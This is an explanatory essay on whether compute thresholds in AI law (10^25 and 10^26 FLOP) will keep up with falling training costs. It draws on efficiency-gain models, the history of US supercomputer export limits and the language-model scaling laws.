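# Will frontier AI capability reach cheaper models faster than compute thresholds anticipate?

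## What a compute threshold assumes about cost and capability

A compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Developers of models above the line take on duties such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft, most of which don't apply to models below it. The European Union set its line at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York chose 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

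Lawmakers want thresholds to track what a model can do, and so how much harm it could cause. They count the arithmetic used in training instead because a model cannot be tested before it exists, and testing it afterward is slow and open to dispute. A developer can estimate the arithmetic before training begins, and the company renting out the computers can check the figure without seeing how the model works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that rough measures like this are also easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but it uses pretraining compute as its example of how such a measure can go wrong.

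A compute threshold depends on how much capability developers can get from a given amount of computation, and that capability keeps increasing. If a threshold stays fixed for long enough, developers will be able to train models below it that do everything its drafters worried about. It is unclear whether the abilities of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, will reach models below the threshold sooner than its drafters allowed for.

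### What the count includes

The AI models these laws address consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a pattern called an architecture. Training feeds the model data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its outputs. Each step takes an enormous number of small calculations called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

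FLOP here means the total number of operations performed, not operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 completes 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week, so ten thousand of them would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost roughly $70 million for a run of that size and $7 million for one of 10^25. Those figures cover only the final run, not staff or failed experiments.

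The case for counting FLOP rests on three loose correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds but still call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use a threshold only as a first filter to select models for closer testing, and would base the safeguards required of a developer on the test results.

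Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Post-training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this is the stage where Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss, the first quantity in the chain above, does not measure what the model learns in post-training.

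A legal compute total that simply adds pretraining and post-training together gives equal weight to operations that add very different amounts of capability. This mattered little while post-training was small. Pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers then began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built on top of GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI judges that spending the same extra compute on more pretraining would have barely raised the score.

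Part of o1-high's gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers, which uses more inference compute, the computation a model consumes each time someone uses it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute plots the fewest tokens (the word fragments a model processes) that any AI agent had used to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take a human longer also need more tokens, so the same weights can succeed with a high token limit and fail with a low one. Yet none of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares imposes any duty based on inference compute.

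Developers also sell models in classes, which are tiers of roughly similar size, price and hardware. Meta's Llama 4 family, for example, included a very large model called Behemoth and two smaller ones trained partly to imitate it, a technique called distillation. A model in a smaller class has fewer weights, so each answer costs less. Capability can therefore become cheaper both to train and to run, but a legal threshold set in training FLOP relates only to the cost of training.

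### Two uses of an efficiency gain

Suppose researchers find a method that trains a model of a given ability with a quarter of the computation. One developer could use it to train a stronger model on the same budget, while another could train a model of the same ability for a quarter of the price.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) is the standard treatment of how cost relates to capability. In its model, a developer invests i dollars to buy b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on hardware. Those operations yield performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on algorithms, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, so on a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the curve moves up and to the left. The leftward movement is the access effect, in which a given performance costs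 less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The upward movement is the performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance.

Pilz and colleagues then follow three kinds of developer: a large investor pushing the frontier, a mid-sized company, and an individual or small research group. A model gains a hypothetical "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first, none of the three can afford to train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor can do so first, then the mid-sized company, and later the individual, but by then the large investor has moved well beyond X. The same improvements spread access and keep the leader ahead. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account by Pilz and coauthor Heim, uses the term "critical period" for the time between the leader's discovery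 of a capability and its wide reproduction, when governments can prepare.

This account is conceptual and makes no claim about how steep the curves are. It also rests on simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later relax. They hold each developer's spending constant, but the leaders' spending has risen steeply, which widens the leader's margin. Computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and computing for GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. They also assume that every developer gets the same efficiency gains, but OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 and withheld almost all of them for GPT-4, and such secrecy slows followers.

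The remaining assumption is that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves, and dropping it has the opposite effect. A small company can rent a leader's model over the internet, under terms the leader controls. If the leader publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, anyone can have the capability at once and the leader cannot take it back. The critical period then shrinks to the time before the release. The leader's margin can also shrink because a task has little room left for improvement. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power barely improves a leader's results on that task while followers catch up.

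In the model, cheaper hardware and better algorithms both lower the dollar cost of Capability X, but only better algorithms lower the FLOP it requires. This matters for legal thresholds set in FLOP, because cheaper chips let more companies afford to cross a threshold without changing which capabilities fall below it.

### The arithmetic of a falling requirement

Let C0 be the training compute a capability needs when it first appears, and let g be the factor by which algorithms and data improve each year. The compute needed t years later is

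C(t) = C0 / g^t.

Take g = 4 purely for illustration, and a capability that first needs 10^26 FLOP.

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same capability | What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth in year-0 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.5 x 10^25 | 4 x 10^26 |
| 2 | about 6 x 10^24 | 1.6 x 10^27 |
| 3 | about 1.6 x 10^24 | 6.4 x 10^27 |

The middle column shows the access effect in FLOP. The right-hand column shows the performance effect in what Epoch AI and others call effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. After two years, a developer can match the old capability with a sixteenth of the computation, or use the full 10^26 FLOP to reach a capability that would once have taken sixteen times as much.

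The dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the FLOP required. If chips also deliver twice the computation per dollar every two years, roughly the historical rate, a run that cost $70 million at the outset can be matched for $2.2 million two years later. The same arithmetic gives the length of the critical period. A follower that starts with a hundredth of the leader's FLOP budget reaches the capability after 3.3 years if its FLOP budget stays fixed, and after about 2.7 years if its dollar budget stays fixed and it buys more computation as chips get cheaper.

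The formula simplifies by using one g for every capability and every size of run, which shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. Epoch AI points to experiments in which the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 x 10^16. If gains generally grow with scale, large spenders benefit more than the table shows, and small developers trying to reproduce modest capabilities benefit less. The formula also depends on what counts as "the same capability", because a cheaper model may match an older one on a benchmark and still do worse at the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

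### Two ways a fixed line goes wrong

A compute threshold can be over-inclusive, catching many models that are no longer remarkable. Heim and Koessler report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a sixteenth of the largest run in two years, and falling chip prices would by then have brought smaller companies over it. Developers who pose little danger would face paperwork, and supervision of those who might be dangerous would be stretched thin. The models caught this way are still capable, since better algorithms make a model trained with 10^26 operations stronger every year. They are unremarkable because the frontier has moved past them or because testing has shown that models of their kind do little harm.

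A threshold can also be under-inclusive, missing capable models trained below it. In the worked example, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP falls below the American thresholds almost immediately and below the European one within two years. Distillation makes this worse, because regulators typically count the smaller model's training compute but not that of the larger model it learned from. Under-inclusion already appears to be happening. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, some of which advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

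Under-inclusion is harder to notice than over-inclusion. A company whose model is covered unnecessarily will complain, and the EU AI Act lets it argue that the model poses no systemic risk. A model below the threshold triggers no notification, so the regulator has to learn of it some other way.

Heim and Koessler observe that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, so that it keeps tracking the same capability, and also a reason to raise it, so that it does not cover start-ups and universities. A single threshold cannot do both, so the choice depends on the purpose of the law. If the aim is to watch whoever is at the frontier, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If the aim is to know about every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall at the rate g. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes this second view of models that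 could cause a catastrophe.

### What "faster than anticipated" means

A compute threshold in a statute contains no forecast, so deciding whether capability reaches cheaper models "faster than compute thresholds anticipate" requires a benchmark. The simplest is the time until regulators next revise the threshold. If the threshold is L and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first needed C0 drops below the threshold after ln(C0/L) / ln(g) years. Migration is too fast if this happens before the revision. When g is 4, a capability that first took ten times the threshold drops below it in 20 months. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to 60, which gives a range of 25 months to under seven. To keep a capability above the threshold for three years at g = 4, a legislature would have to set the threshold at 1/64 of the compute the capability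 needs today.

Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators might leave a buffer of about a factor of ten for future improvements in post-training, and that the American government should review its threshold every couple of months. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers that relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Both sides agree that efficiency gains make a threshold less effective, but they disagree about how fast this happens and whether regulators can keep up.

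Heim and Koessler point out that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how quickly a compute threshold must fall to keep tracking the same risk, because defences improve too. A new hacking ability that reaches a cheap model after two years does less damage if software companies have used that time to fix the flaws it exposes. In a field where attack is much easier than defence, the delay may help very little.

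The formula gives the earliest date on which someone could train a model with a given capability using less compute than the threshold. Developers also need a reason to train one. If they put every efficiency gain into stronger models at constant cost, the threshold would still cover the strongest systems and few cheaper equivalents would appear. But companies pay for inference on every answer they sell, so they have a strong commercial reason to build the cheaper models as well.

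## Cheaper classes of computer and the export limits they exceeded, 1965 to 2006

Computer makers faced the choice between more capable and cheaper products decades before AI companies did. As components improved, some firms sold faster machines at the old price and others sold comparable machines for less. By the 1990s the cheaper machines were exceeding the limits that the United States and its allies had set on exports of fast computers.

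### Bell's law and Grosch's law

*Effect of Technology on Near Term Computer Structures*, a 1972 paper by the computer engineer Gordon Bell with Chen and Rege, compared how makers of large general-purpose computers and makers of minicomputers used better components. Minicomputers were small machines that ran equipment in factories and laboratories. The paper called the market for large computers "cost-limited" because buyers always had more work than they could afford to run. Computing centres went on spending about the same amount, and makers used each improvement to increase performance. The paper called the minicomputer market "application-limited" because a minicomputer usually had one job of a fixed size, such as controlling an industrial process. In this market, makers used improvements to lower prices. Minicomputer performance rose only about tenfold during the 1960s, while prices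 fell steadily.

*Some Effects of LSI on Minicomputers*, by Bell, Gale and Kaman, describes a third option for makers, which was to build machines that older components had ruled out, such as very large parallel computers. It also notes that a cheap machine could succeed without matching a more expensive one. A single-chip version of DEC's PDP-8 minicomputer would run at an eighth to a fifth of the usual speed and disappoint many existing customers, but it would probably open markets that the full-price machine could not reach.

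Bell later generalized these observations into a theory known as Bell's law, in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008). He defines a computer class as a set of machines in one price range that share a programming environment, a network and a way of interacting with users. Classes evolve along three paths. Makers of an established class hold its price and raise its performance. Supercomputer builders make the largest machine that anyone will pay for. Other makers build a "minimal" computer at a much lower price, and about once a decade one of these starts a new class with its own software, uses and industry. The interval is about a decade because component density rose about a hundredfold in that time, which let a much smaller machine do what its predecessor had done.

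A class of computer disappears when a cheaper class can do the same work. Any programmable computer can imitate another if it has enough memory and the right connections. The cheaper class also tends to improve faster because it sells in larger numbers. Bell estimates that each doubling of total units produced cuts the cost per unit by 10 to 15%.

In a longer draft, Bell (2007) explained why an established class of computer holds its price. Suppose a computer has a performance of 4, a price of 1, and running and maintenance costs of 3. Its performance per unit of total cost is 4/4, or 1. A new model with twice the performance at the same price raises that to 8/4, or 2. A new model with the old performance at three-quarters of the price gives 4/3.75, or 1.07, and even a quarter of the price would give only 1.23. Existing customers also had software and data that Bell valued at 10 to 100 times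 the hardware, so they stayed with a compatible line and chose more speed over a lower price. Most buyers of a new, cheaper class therefore came from outside the old one.

In 1953 Herbert Grosch proposed that the cost of a calculation falls with the square root of a machine's speed, so a computer that costs twice as much is four times as fast. This rule, known as Grosch's law, seemed to leave small computers little future. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reproduces his example, in which a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a large machine did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. An organisation that believed Grosch would buy the biggest machine it could afford and share it. If his rule had held permanently, the cheapest computing would have stayed in a few large installations that a government could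 easily watch.

Both laws can be true at once, because Grosch compared machines on sale at the same time, whereas Bell described how prices and performance change over the years. Kenneth Knight's data on computers of the 1950s and 1960s gave an exponent close to Grosch's, although The Shape of Code finds a poorer match when it fits each year separately. Support for Grosch's law weakened once small computers became common. *Economies of scale in computing* found constant returns in 1980s prices and performance, meaning that a dollar bought about as much computing in a large system as in a small one. Phillip Ein-Dor, in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law held within groups of computers of similar size and power but not across groups.

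Microprocessors, complete processors on a single chip, ended Grosch's law. Makers of small computers bought them in such numbers that large machines with custom processors could not compete, and makers of large machines then switched to the same chips. Grosch defended his law in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, arguing that a $5,000 desktop stops being cheap once its owner adds the disks, printers and software that real work requires. A working system does cost far more than its processor, but large computers built from small-computer chips no longer had a separate technology that gave more computing per dollar at larger sizes. According to The Shape of Code, today's large systems still have economies of scale, which come from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs over many machines.

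### From mainframes to phones

The first commercial mainframe in the United States was Remington Rand's UNIVAC 1 of 1951. Computers of its class cost $1 million or more (about $8.5 million in 2007 dollars). By Bell's figures, the top price for the class rose to about $4 million and stayed there while performance grew. DEC's PDP-8, which Bell counts as the first minicomputer, arrived in 1965 at $18,000. DEC produced about a dozen versions, always aiming for the lowest cost, and by 1975 had begun to put the machine on a single chip.

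For a long time, minicomputers did not affect mainframe prices. They were used for control jobs that did not justify a million-dollar machine, and mainframe makers went on selling more performance at the old price. The price range of minicomputers then widened in both directions. With DEC's VAX line, it ran from $10,000 to $1 million, and the most expensive models competed with IBM's smaller mainframes. Of the 92 companies formed to make minicomputers, only IBM and HP still sold machines in that class by 2000, with very different designs.

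Personal computers grew out of the microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971 for use in a calculator. Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack released home computers in 1977, and IBM followed with its PC in 1981. At about the same time, Apollo, Sun and others began selling workstations, which were more powerful desktop machines for engineers. Bell says the PC had absorbed the workstation class by 1990, which looks too early. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) still valued the low- and mid-range workstation market at $30 billion a year, against $75 billion for PCs. The PC followed the constant-price path. Apple's 1984 Macintosh cost $2,495 and had 128 kilobytes of memory, while a 2007 Macintosh cost $1,500 and had a gigabyte, about 8,000 times as much.

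Microprocessors then spread to the largest machines. Makers first put several into one computer with shared memory. According to Bell, these machines displaced older minicomputers in about 1990 and mainframes in about 1995, though mainframes kept a smaller role because IBM's customers still had decades of software to run. Supercomputer builders linked whole computers into clusters. From the mid-1990s clusters largely replaced vector supercomputers, whose custom processors applied one instruction to a long row of numbers. More than 40 firms tried to build parallel machines from microprocessors between the mid-1980s and 2000 and went out of business. Some vector machines remained, and one of them, NEC's Earth Simulator, was the world's fastest computer from 2002 to 2005. Supercomputers survived as a price class, but customers could now buy machines made of the same components for anything from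 a few thousand dollars to several hundred million.

Bell expected phones, the next class, to sell in the billions, many for under $100, and to take over much of what people did on PCs, which was mostly email and web browsing. They did take over many of those uses, though people still bought PCs for heavier work. Phones also followed the constant-price path almost from the start. According to Asian Scientist's *An Exemplary Engineer* (2017), in the decade after the first iPhone, processor speed quadrupled, storage grew 16-fold and memory grew 20-fold, at not much higher cost.

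### The first limits on fast computers

The United States and its allies formed a committee, CoCom, in 1949 to coordinate controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, almost any computer sale to a communist country needed US Commerce Department approval. As Goodman and colleagues recount, the PC made that rule impossible to enforce. Manufacturers around the world sold millions of small machines through dealers whom no agency could track, and in January 1985 Commerce lifted the requirement for the first of them, including IBM's PC-XT.

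Faster machines were easier to control because almost all of them came from the United States and Japan. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate exports of about ten named computers, and they added new ones that exceeded 100 megaflops (100 million floating-point operations a second). Congress then required a published definition of a supercomputer, and in December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the 1976 Cray-1. Industry called this too low. A revised proposal in January 1990 had three levels, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, with stricter safeguards for riskier destinations.

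In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on a single limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS was the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), a measure that CoCom had adopted the year before. Officials calculated CTP from hardware specifications, without running any software. For scientific computers it was close to megaflops, but it also counted other kinds of operation and adjusted for the length of the numbers involved. The White House justified the limit by citing the use of supercomputers in designing nuclear weapons and missiles, and President George H. W. Bush also cited code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare.

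The new limit stayed in force until 1994, and some workstations passed it well before then. When President Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because her company was now building workstations above it. Those machines also exceeded the Cray-1's peak speed, so the lag from supercomputer to workstation was at most 17 years. Intel's Pentium Pro, a desktop PC processor released in late 1995, had a peak of 200 megaflops (one floating-point operation per clock cycle at up to 200 million cycles a second), against the Cray-1's 160. The lag to a desktop PC was therefore about 20 years on peak speed, the measure closest to the one the export rules used. The lag would be somewhat different on real programs, because machines fall short of their peak speeds by different margins. If Commerce had kept its 1988 proposal, it would have classed desktop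 PCs as supercomputers within eight years.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them to the state of the technology. The government instead kept renegotiating the threshold. In September 1993, a Clinton administration report on promoting exports proposed raising it to 2,000 MTOPS, but talks with Japan led to a limit of 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. A year later officials began another review, and this time the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of how to choose the threshold.

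### The Stanford test for choosing a limit

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart carried out that study at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control. They started from three conditions that had to hold for any limit to make sense:

1. Some problems important to national security need fast computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
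3. Governments can actually control the computers in question.

If either of the first two fails, a limit has no purpose, and if the third fails, it has no effect. Goodman and colleagues used the first and third to calculate a range in which a limit could be set.

The bottom of the range was the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could no longer control, or of the best machine a country of concern could build for itself, if that was faster. How well governments could control a computer depended on its size and age, the number sold, the price of the cheapest version, whether independent dealers handled it, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. Companies thought they could keep track of about 200 units, or perhaps a few thousand, but not tens of thousands. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor server for $128,000 that its owner could expand, without the company's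 help, into an 18-processor machine that cost $1.2 million new. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such models became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale, when second-hand dealers had begun to handle them. That put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

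The top of the range depended on what military users needed. Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications and asked some of the people who ran them for the least powerful computer that would do the job, which few had considered before. They found one cluster of applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, including some radar and acoustic-sensor work, and another starting at about 10,000, including military weather forecasting. A limit above those figures would have allowed unrestricted export of computers powerful enough for these applications. In 1995, a government could therefore set the limit anywhere between about 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues saw little reason to go higher as long as the computers whose export could not be controlled were too weak for the applications just above 7,000.

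The range moved over time, and applications fell out of it as faster uncontrollable machines raised its lower end and better algorithms reduced the computing that a given problem required. Meanwhile, engineers with bigger computers attempted larger problems, so both the access effect and the performance effect described by Pilz and colleagues affected the design of fighter aircraft. Goodman and colleagues judged that computers capable of designing a first-generation nuclear weapon were already beyond control, and that the computers needed for most applications of security interest either were too or would be before 2000. They did not expect the range to vanish soon, because some new applications would always need the fastest machines available. They recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year, because few detailed forecasts would stay accurate for longer.

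### The 1996 rules and the GAO's criticisms

In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single limit with four groups of countries. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan. They needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS going to much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Sales to a third group, which included Russia and China, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones. The rules barred nearly all sales to countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Licences issued for computer exports fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

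Exporters soon sent several machines to Russia and China without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating export law and paid an $8.5 million fine. The Senate asked Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine the basis for the decision, and GAO did so in *Export Controls* (1998).

The GAO objected mainly that the Stanford study had asserted, without showing, that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had listed the factors that mattered but gave only loose cut-offs for them, and they called the cost of stopping leaks intolerable without estimating it. The GAO's own check on foreign supply suggested that exports could be controlled. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and had to obey American rules, while Japan,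 Germany and Britain had similar controls, so countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The government also had no evidence that anyone had covertly upgraded an exported computer past the limit.

This criticism of the evidence is fair, but it applies to only part of the argument. New sales from other countries were only one route to a fast computer, and the Stanford case rested more on resale and on upgrades by owners. The agencies' lack of evidence of covert upgrades is weak evidence that there were none, because no one was in a position to see them. Inspectors who visited exported machines could confirm where a computer was but not what it was doing, and China refused the visits altogether.

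The GAO's second criticism, which was harder to answer, was that the government raised the limits without assessing what countries of concern could do with faster computers. It had asked the Stanford team to do this, but the team described only American uses because Washington did not collect the necessary data on other countries. The Energy Department completed a study only in June 1998, two and a half years after the change, and found that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme the most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. Officials also could not explain why they set the limit for military buyers in Russia and China at 2,000 MTOPS when the study they relied on said controls were already ineffective at 4,000.

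### Later rises and a new measure

Congress had tightened the rules before the GAO reported. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to the Russia and China group, and required Commerce to check on the machines afterwards. In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, published a follow-up study through CISAC, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. It suggested that officials review each computer at the highest performance an owner could upgrade it to. The Commerce Department said when it announced the study's release that the technology was changing at an "astounding rate". According to a description of the study, it became much of the basis for the next major changes to the limits, in 1999. The limits rose further after that.

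| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in Russia and China |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 MTOPS |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The government justified each rise in much the same way, arguing that manufacturers were selling, or would soon sell, ordinary business machines at the old limit. Some members of Congress doubted this, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), testimony given to the Senate that February, reported continuing concern over the government's rationale. Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the amount of computing that a dollar bought grew about tenfold every four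 years over the 1980s and 1990s, which works out to a factor of 1.8 a year. The limit therefore kept up with the market in the long run, but it rose in jumps that left it out of date for a year or two at a time.

Clusters were a harder problem for export controls than faster chips. A buyer could join many small computers, each below the limit, into one powerful system, and there was no approved way to calculate the CTP of a network of workstations. Exporters also could not keep track of workstations and PCs. By 2006, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defined high-performance computers to include clusters of these easily available machines.

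In April 2006 Commerce replaced CTP with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only floating-point operations on 64-bit numbers, the kind needed for scientific work, and multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second) allowed an ordinary microprocessor system up to 2.5 teraflops and a vector machine up to 0.83. Goodman and colleagues had pointed out in 1995 that two computers with the same CTP could differ greatly in useful work, and the weights addressed this weakness. The new measure still left out memory and the speed of the links between processors, which often determine whether a cluster can handle a problem.

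### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Export officials and AI legislators both set a numerical limit in advance for a technology that improves every year, and both had to deal with improvements made after the point of measurement. Just as a customer could add processors to a machine that shipped below the limit, a developer can add capability to an existing model with a little extra training, as OpenAI probably did with o1-high. The Stanford method could also transfer fairly directly to AI. Each year, a legislature could ask which capabilities anyone can now obtain without supervision and which dangerous ones still require more computation than that, and set the threshold between the two. It would have the same problem the Stanford team had with Russian and Chinese laboratories, because those who most need watching do not report how little computation they need.

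When the export limit fell behind the market, it covered ordinary workstations, and their makers complained to Congress, to the press and once to the president in person. That pressure is why the limit kept rising. A training threshold that misses capable models brings no such complaints, so its errors may go unnoticed.

A more important difference is that someone has to build, ship and install every computer. Fast machines therefore spread only as quickly as factories and dealers could supply them, and the Stanford team could allow two years before a machine could no longer be controlled. Copying the weights of an AI model costs almost nothing. Once a developer publishes them, supplying a thousand users is no harder than supplying one, and there is no installed base to wait for. Users still need chips to run the model, which is one reason governments now control exports of AI chips. A company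 that keeps its weights private can cut off a customer at any time, which Cray could not do once it had sold a machine.

The two kinds of limit also measure different things. CTP measured a computer's performance, and officials could calculate it from a specification sheet. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS in 2002 did about as much arithmetic per second as one with that rating in 1996, although better algorithms had made those operations more useful. Training compute is the amount of computation a developer used to make a model, and two models trained with 10^26 FLOP in different years can differ greatly in what they can do. Inspectors cannot calculate training compute from the finished weights, so they have to rely on records from the developer or the company that rented out the chips.

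## How training compute became a legal line, 2020 to 2024

Two sets of experiments on language models, published in 2020 and 2022, found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers use more computation to train it. Because no specification sheet lists what an AI model can do, these results offered lawmakers a substitute measure, the amount of computation used in training.

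### The scaling laws

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. They also varied the shape of the network, the length of the passages and the amount of text processed before each weight update. They measured each model's loss on text kept out of training. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

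The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. The number of parameters, the amount of text and the training compute mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a power law in each. For compute, with a budget sensibly divided between a larger model and more text, the law is

L(C) = (K / C)^0.05,

where L is the loss, C the training compute and K a constant. Because the exponent is so small, returns diminish steeply. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, the next tenfold increase lowers it by another 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. But the trend held across eight orders of magnitude with no sign of a break at the top, though Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten eventually.

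Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer can use the same FLOP to train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. They recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

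In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested that advice with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size for every budget, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest saw too little text. These best sizes implied that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had measured loss. The earlier team took readings partway through runs whose settings suited longer training, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

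Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, scoring over seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and it cost less to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that later work has mostly confirmed the equal-growth rule, although the best balance shifts towards less text when the text is of higher quality.

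The Chinchilla paper supported using compute as a proxy for capability, because it confirmed that loss falls predictably as training compute rises. It also exposed a weakness, since a compute threshold would treat Chinchilla and Gopher the same even though Chinchilla performed better.

Particular abilities do not improve smoothly as loss falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 x 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article counters that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Lawmakers could therefore expect a larger model to be better without knowing what new abilities it would have, which was a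 reason to look closely at any model larger than those before it.

The fourfold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs came mostly from higher spending. Until about 2010, training compute had kept pace with improvements in chips, doubling roughly every two years. Because frontier runs had become expensive, a high enough threshold would apply to a few rich companies and exempt universities and start-ups.

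### One line above GPT-4 and one below it

Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* reported a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model on sale in 2023, was trained with about 2 x 10^25 FLOP. Neither the American nor the European law gives a reason for its threshold, but the two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, are the powers of ten on either side of that figure.

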